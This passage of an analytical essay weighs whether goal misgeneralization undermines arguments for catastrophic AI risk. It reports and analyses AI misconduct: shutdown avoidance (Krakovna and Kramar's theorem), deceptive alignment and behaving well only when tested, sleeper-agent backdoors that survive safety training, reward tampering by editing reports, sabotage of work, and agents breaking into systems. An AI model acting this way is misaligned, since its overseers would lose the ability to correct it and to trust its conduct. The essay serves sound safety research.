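| Agent trained on 25 steps continues to collect shields | Skill retained, aim changed | The change was partial, since it still ate some apples |
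| Anthropic's model cheats and then sabotages other work | Skill retained, aim changed | Most of its attempts at that work contained no sabotage |
| Agent gets stuck when its view is upside down | Skill lost | None |
| Models fail at ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 | Skill lost | They may have guessed the wrong aim, or the harness may have held them back |
| Errors scatter more during long reasoning | Skill lost | Scattered outcomes can come from a steady aim |
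| Training on insecure code leads to talk of harming people | Unclear | It may have removed a restraint without adding an aim |
| Models behave better when they recognize a test | Unclear | They may care about the rules or about passing |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Unclear | The record of their training could show whether the aim was new |

"Skill lost" slightly exaggerates the ARC-AGI-3 result, since the models had never shown that they could play such games. To settle the three unclear cases, an experimenter would have to separate the possible aims, for example by giving a model a task in which following the rules lowers its score and nothing suggests a test. Langosco and colleagues could do this by moving a coin. With a language model, it is much harder to change one thing and be sure the model doesn't notice anything else.

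## Whether the objection defeats arguments for catastrophic AI risk

As far as anyone knows, no AI system has yet had a realistic chance to take power from humanity. A prediction about what one would do with such a chance therefore concerns a situation outside all its training. One common way to reach the prediction has four steps:

1. Training favors systems that act as if they were maximizing something.
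2. They will keep doing so in situations absent from training, including chances to gain power or avoid correction.
3. What they pursue there will differ from what their developers want.
4. Power helps with most such aims, so they will seek it.

Published versions of the argument are usually more detailed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) sets out and then criticizes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version, which has six premises. The first two are that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. The third is that agents with the right aims will be much harder to build than agents with wrong aims that still look attractive to deploy. The last three are that some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people, that the problem will grow until humanity has lost control entirely,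 and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe. Because the first two premises concern what companies can and will want to build, Carlsmith doesn't have to infer from training alone that the systems will be agents. The four-step version relies on that inference, which exposes it to Winter's objection.

### What the objection removes and what it adds

Suppose a company trains two AI assistants to buy office supplies, and both get the same excellent prices throughout training. The first works out which action would save the most money. The second has learned to ask three suppliers for quotes and take the cheapest. Then a supplier accidentally gives both assistants control of its price list. The first may rewrite the prices, while the second will ask for three quotes as usual. Both fit step 1, but only the first fits step 2. Since no purchase in training involved control of a price list,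 the company can't tell from the training score which assistant it has.

The same reasoning makes step 3 more plausible. Even if the company knew it had the calculating assistant, it might not be able to tell from the training record whether the assistant was pursuing low spending or a high figure in the monthly savings report. The two occurred together while the assistant could not edit the report.

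But this shows only that the aim *may* differ from the one the developers intended, whereas step 3 is the claim that it *will*. A defender of the argument who uses Winter's objection in step 3 must also apply it to step 2. If training doesn't determine behavior in new situations, a system with a chance to seize power might instead get stuck or carry on with its routine. A catastrophe of this kind requires the system's skills to carry over to new situations when the intended aim doesn't. That combination has appeared in experiments on particular systems, but a defender still needs a reason to expect it when a system could seize power.

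Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known defenders of the risk argument, start from something close to Winter's objection in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Hanson (2025) paraphrases them in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* as saying that we can infer little about what a mind will want outside the context that shaped it from knowing that natural selection or training produced it. This claim is about *which* things the mind will want, so the further claim that it will want anything, and pursue it competently, needs separate support.

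### Coherence arguments

Some people have looked for that support in decision theory. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. After three swaps, it has its original drink and three fewer pennies. Coherence arguments show that, under certain assumptions, an agent can avoid all such losses only by acting as if it maximized expected utility, the average of some numerical measure of value. A very capable AI would presumably avoid these losses, so it seems to follow that it would maximize something in every situation, including those absent from its training.

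Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* replies that any behavior can be described as maximizing expected utility. For any decision rule, one can define a utility function that gives 1 point for each action the rule prescribes and 0 for any other. A system that follows the rule then always gets the highest possible score. By this standard, the assistant that always asks for three quotes is a perfect maximizer. Knowing that an AI will maximize *something* therefore doesn't tell us whether it would take control of a supplier's prices.

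AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* replies that coherence still creates pressure to pursue goals. An agent that cares about its money has a reason to stop paying for circular swaps, but this assumes that the agent already cares about outcomes, which is the point in dispute. If the pressure comes from training instead, it acts only on swaps that occur in training, so Winter's objection applies again.

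Companies train agents to produce results, such as working programs and completed orders, which is a better reason than coherence to expect goal-directed systems. How far these agents pursue results beyond their training tasks is an empirical question, so we can't infer the answer from coherence.

### Human evolution and sweet foods

Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on an analogy with human evolution. In prehistoric times, people who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* explains that this selected for people who enjoyed the taste of sugar, rather than people who desired calories. Once people had more control over their surroundings, they made artificial sweeteners such as sucralose, the book's example, which lack the nutritional value that had made the taste useful. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares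 said that slight deviations in a small AI during training could similarly become very large when the AI is smarter.

The example supports the argument better than the mayflies do, because mayflies blunder onto the asphalt road, whereas people used chemistry, which natural selection had never acted on, to get a taste they liked. It illustrates steps 2 and 3 together by showing that selection can produce a system that pursues an old aim by new means, even when that aim is no longer tied to what helped its ancestors survive.

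The analogy illustrates step 4 less well, because most people with a sweet tooth don't sacrifice everything else for it. They also want to be healthy and to have friends, and many use sucralose to avoid gaining weight. The analogy also doesn't show how often training will have such results. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes the book for offering an extended metaphor and no theory that data could refute.

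*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) disputes another use of evolution, as a precedent for a sudden jump in AI ability. Humans gained abilities far faster than natural selection could have added them, and some people expect an AI to gain abilities faster than its training could add them. Pope points out that each generation of animals learns an enormous amount but loses nearly all of it at death, while selection only slightly changes inherited traits. Human culture let people keep much more of what they learned. Each step of AI training already builds on what the system learned before, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same jump.

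*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that we don't usually discard a precedent just because we can explain it. That is fair, but a precedent is weaker evidence when its cause is absent from the new case. Pope's criticism leaves the example of sweet foods mostly intact, since a taste can stop tracking nutritional value without any sudden jump.

A more important difference is that developers can anticipate some new situations and train for them, whereas natural selection could not foresee sucralose. Randomly placing the coin in just 2 per cent of CoinRun training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares agrees that people who foresee such difficulties have a better chance than natural selection had, though he finds current proposals inadequate.

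### Systems that plan

Developers would not need a selection argument for step 2 if they could show that a system is an optimizer. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) takes this approach, describing such a system as one that plans toward goals it represents internally.

Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with three learned models. One estimates the current state, another predicts how actions will change it, and the third predicts the reward. PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and moves its plan toward those with high predicted reward. Such a system can evaluate an action it never took in training, although its predictions may be wrong.

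It is less clear whether networks without separate planning components also plan. The world-model theorems show that wide competence requires knowledge of the environment, but not that an agent uses this knowledge to plan. Ngo and colleagues say their argument needs only a trend toward more planning. They expect developers to design systems that plan more, because planning uses limited data efficiently and helps with long tasks.

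Not every planner has a reason to seek lasting power. A robot whose only goal is to deliver a cup of coffee has a reason to stay switched on until it delivers the coffee, but not afterwards. Ngo and colleagues are therefore mainly concerned with broadly scoped goals, which apply over long periods, at large scales or in unprecedented situations. They suggest that training may produce such goals because a goal with fewer restrictions can be simpler to represent. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French, as if it had learned "follow instructions" without "in English".

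This is evidence that an aim can extend beyond training, but the developers wanted this aim. The same model also competently answered questions its developers had not meant it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. Ngo and colleagues mention a conjecture that this was goal misgeneralization. If so, the model had learned an aim close to the intended one but too broad. The harm came from the model obeying requests it should have refused, rather than from resisting control.

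### Whether the world corrects skills but not aims

Soares thinks an AI's capabilities will generalize further than its alignment (the fit between its aims and what its developers want). He expects that some system will eventually master fields such as physics and bioengineering without being trained for its most impressive feats, much as people reached the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He thinks the system's good behavior will then turn out to be shallow.

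Soares's explanation is that systems learn the same lessons about how to think accurately from many different tasks, and that a simple logical structure underlies those lessons. A system can approach that structure from many starting points. He sees no comparably strong pull toward the objectives that its developers prefer.

Suppose the office assistant wrongly believes that a supplier delivers paper on Mondays. When its order arrives on Thursday, the assistant can correct its belief. If it wrongly aims for a high figure in the savings report, it edits the report and the figure goes up as it predicted, which gives it no reason to change its aim. Ngo and colleagues describe a similar effect in agents like PlaNet. If the model that predicts rewards is biased, improving the model that predicts the effects of actions can make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

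This defense of step 2 explains better than the others why skill might survive a change when the intended aim doesn't. But correction takes time, as it did for firms recovering from a change in prices. When the assistant first meets a new kind of supplier, it has only its old beliefs, and if it no longer learns after training, it will keep them. The explanation therefore applies more to where a system that continues to learn will end up than to its first action in a new situation.

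People can also correct aims. A company that discovers the false report in time can retrain or replace the assistant. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* presents the opposite case to Soares's, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, and traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. The assistant gets feedback about its conduct as well as its beliefs if someone checks every purchase, but mostly about its beliefs if it works alone for months.

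A commenter on Soares's post asked why accurate thinking and the persistent pursuit of goals should develop at the same time. Matter and energy are equivalent, but people learned to harness vast amounts of energy without learning to create piles of matter. Likewise, an AI might become an excellent scientist long before it pursued anything consistently. Even if the two abilities share a logical structure, that doesn't show how far apart in time they will appear.

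### Familiar parts of a new situation

Step 2 would also be easier to defend if a chance to gain power were less novel than it looks. Ngo and colleagues note that many real tasks require an agent to acquire resources, so training could repeatedly reinforce acquiring them. An agent that has asked for more computing time in a thousand projects might treat control of a whole data center as one more resource to acquire. Training may also favor carrying on, because an agent that stops halfway rarely finishes its task.

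But the familiar parts of a novel situation can include restraints, since training can contain requests to stop, rules about access and examples of agents accepting a refusal. If the habit of acquiring resources carries over, the habit of accepting limits may too. If the two habits never seriously conflicted in training, training doesn't show which would prevail.

Thorstad thinks that broader training makes bad generalizations less likely. In one of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent needed keys to open chests, and keys were scarce in training. When keys became plentiful, it collected far more than it could use. Thorstad observes that any current language model can explain why this is a mistake. He also told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up research.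 GPT-4o answered that it would not, because it would want to end suffering rather than cause more.

The answer shows that the model recognizes the moral objection when someone describes the plan to it. The answer is weaker evidence of how the model would act, because models don't always follow the principles they state. In Baines and colleagues' experiments, the model that dispatched ships still recited its charter after further training had taught it to put profit first.

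### Krakovna and Kramar's shutdown theorem

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, calculate what a trained agent would do when it first faces a choice between shutting down and carrying on. They assume that training has given the agent a reward function under which all its actions in training were optimal, and they call the set of all such functions the training-compatible goal set. For CoinRun, the set includes functions that reward reaching the coin and others that reward reaching the end of the level.

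The proof uses the same gap as Winter's objection. Rewards for states the agent never visited had no effect on its behavior in training, so swapping them produces another training-compatible goal. Suppose the agent can either shut down for a single reward of 5 or carry on to one of three rooms, A, B and C, where it can stay forever. It gets 0.1 per step in room A, 0.2 in B and 0.3 in C. If each future reward counts 10 per cent less than the one before, staying in a room is worth ten times its reward per step. The table gives the value of each choice under this goal, and after swapping the shutdown reward with that of each room.

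| Goal | Shut down | Room A | Room B | Room C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Shut down |
| Swapped with A | 0.1 | 50 | 2 | 3 | Room A |
| Swapped with B | 0.2 | 1 | 50 | 3 | Room B |
| Swapped with C | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 50 | Room C |

Every goal that favors shutting down can be turned into three different goals that favor carrying on, so at least three quarters of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With *n* rooms, the share is at least *n*/(*n* + 1), or 99 per cent for 99 rooms.

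Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal in training.
- Training picks this goal at random from the training-compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The agent gives enough weight to future rewards.
- The agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

The requirement that no reward is negative matters because, when rewards are negative, shutting down can remain the best choice even after the rewards are swapped. Suppose shutting down gives a reward of −1 once and staying in a room gives −2 per step. The agent should shut down. After a swap, shutting down gives −2 once and staying gives −1 per step, for a total of −10, so the agent should still shut down.

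The assumption that the agent learns a goal already contains step 2, because in this model an agent with a goal chooses whatever is best by that goal in any situation. Suppose instead that the agent has only a decision rule, and that in each of ten new situations it has four options, one of which is to shut down. If every rule is equally likely, the agent avoids shutdown all ten times with probability 0.75¹⁰, about 6 per cent. In the example with the rooms, three quarters of the goals lead it to avoid shutdown every time. We can't tell from the training record whether to count rules or goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly notes that Krakovna and Kramar replace the assumption of optimal behavior with an assumption about goals that fit training, and so still depend on an idealization.

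### Counting goals

Picking a goal at random is also a strong assumption. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticize a related argument about schemers, AI systems that pretend to share their developers' aims while planning to gain power. According to that argument, there seem to be more possible schemers than non-schemers, because a schemer could have many different goals while a system that isn't scheming must have benign ones.

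An outcome can be likely even if it is one of a vast number of possibilities. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label a hundred new photographs as cats or dogs, and only one is entirely correct, yet a well-trained network can get nearly all of them right because its training favors some rules over others. One could reply that researchers had to discover training methods that work on new photographs, and may not yet have found equally reliable methods for instilling aims. That concern is reasonable, but it depends on what the training methods do, not on how many goals are possible.

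Thorstad shows that the count also depends on how one describes the options. He criticizes an earlier proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, under most ways of rearranging rewards, states that keep more options open are at least as good as states that keep fewer. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a closed network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and there are three rooms outside it, a random rearrangement puts the highest reward in Dreamland 97 per cent of the time, so a patient agent that can stay in any state would nearly always go there.

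Developers could therefore remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland, which seems too easy. But if a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike, then counting states is not a good way to predict whether it would accept shutdown.

### How much power an agent would seek

An agent might not do whatever it takes to gain power, even if power would help it achieve its aims. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. A catastrophe requires an agent that cares so little about what happens to people that it would permanently disempower them.

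Ngo and colleagues answer that even a small flaw in an agent's restraints may matter if the agent searches hard for ways around them. Suppose an AI wants to make money and has also learned to be honest, but its idea of honesty wrongly permits one dishonest strategy in a thousand. If it considers ten dishonest strategies, the chance that it wrongly permits at least one is about 1 per cent. If it considers 5,000, the chance is over 99 per cent, and the AI may choose a permitted one if it is profitable.

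This answer makes step 4 depend on step 2 again. A flawed idea of honesty becomes dangerous when the AI compares thousands of strategies by their effects, as an optimizer would. An AI that follows familiar routines might have the same flaw for years without ever finding a dishonest strategy that the flaw permits.

### Harm without maximization

AI can do serious harm without pursuing anything. Hadshar describes a health-care screening program deployed in 2019 that predicted the cost of patients' care. Less money went to Black patients because access to care was unequal, so the program rated them as less sick than White patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. It did this without planning or seeking power, so evidence that a system is only an as-if maximizer is not evidence that it is safe.

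Such harm could become much worse if many institutions relied on the same program. Suppose 1,000 power companies use different control programs, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in an unprecedented storm. About ten will fail, and the others can help restore the supply. If all the companies use identical copies of one program, the average number of failures is the same, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 will fail together, leaving none able to help.

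Winter's objection doesn't defeat this argument for catastrophe, because the argument depends on trained systems failing in new conditions. But it doesn't explain why people would lose control permanently. A faulty control program doesn't resist the engineers who come to replace it, so the loss would have to be irreparable before they arrived.

### What good conduct in tests can show

Winter's objection also limits how much we can infer from good behavior. If the office assistant made 10,000 purchases without altering a supplier's prices, but never had access to a price list, its record doesn't show what it would do with access. A skeptic who rejects step 2 because training included no chance to seize power can't cite good conduct in training as proof that the system would decline such a chance. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) starts from an agent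 that accepts shutdown and examines how fragile this behavior is. Passing a test doesn't by itself show how fragile the behavior is.

Training may even preserve a system that behaves well only temporarily. Ngo and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. A short-sighted AI that acts on a misaligned aim in training gets a low reward, and training changes the AI. A far-sighted AI with the same aim may behave well, because a high reward makes people more likely to deploy it and makes training less likely to change its aim. In training, it behaves like an AI that shares its developers' aims, just as the orthodox and full-cost firms behaved alike at a price of 10.

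A system doesn't need far-sighted plans to pass a test in this way. Ngo and colleagues mention digital organisms that evolved to recognize when they were being evaluated, stop an unwanted behavior during the evaluation, and resume it afterwards. They also cite work in which Evan Hubinger and others trained language models to behave well until a certain calendar date and badly after it. In the largest models, the bad behavior often survived safety training. Since the researchers had trained it in deliberately, this shows that such behavior can persist, but not that ordinary training would produce it.

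The limit also applies to alarming results, since a model that sabotages work in an artificial test has shown only what it does in situations like that test. Soares says in advance that good answers to moral questions should not reassure anyone, because he expects them from systems whose alignment will later fail. He admits the awkward consequence that most of the advance warning he expects is evidence people have already seen. To tell his prediction apart from a more hopeful one, researchers would need evidence of how a system chooses its actions, or tests that distinguish between the aims it might have.

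### Errors that nobody can undo

When a firm's old rule fails, its losses can start selection again under the new conditions. Developers can also add a situation to an AI's training after the AI has handled it badly. If the first error is irreversible and large enough, nobody can make such a correction. Soares regards alignment as a normal scientific problem of a kind people have solved before, but thinks people will probably have to master it before they have had much time to work with general AI.

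Irreversible errors are hard to rule out even when tests match real use exactly. Suppose an AI has passed 3,000 tests without a serious error. If its true error rate were 0.1 per cent, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. At that rate, 10,000 uses would produce ten serious errors on average. Developers who can repair the damage will learn from the first few errors and lower the rate. If every serious error does permanent damage, avoiding that damage requires all 10,000 uses to be free of serious errors, and the chance of that is about 1 in 22,000.

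Developers can rehearse some dangerous situations on a small scale, for example by leaving a password to an unimportant system where an AI will find it. Suppose an AI will gain access to 20 new kinds of system, with an independent 1 per cent chance of an irreversible error each time. The chance of at least one error is 18 per cent, or 2 per cent if rehearsals let developers prevent nine in ten such errors. But a rehearsal helps only if the AI behaves in it as it would in the real case, and nobody can safely rehearse giving an AI the power to overcome all resistance.

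An error would be permanent, which makes it worse but not more likely. Hadshar concludes that the evidence doesn't justify great confidence that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk, or that it poses none, and finds this uncertainty itself worrying. Thorstad argues that the case for such risks must be strong enough to justify the attention they get from governments.

Suppose that delaying an AI for a year of further tests does 1 unit of harm and a catastrophe would do 1,000. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Using the year to find out how the AI chooses its actions might achieve that even if the risk is only 1 per cent, whereas repeating familiar tests might not, even if the risk is high.
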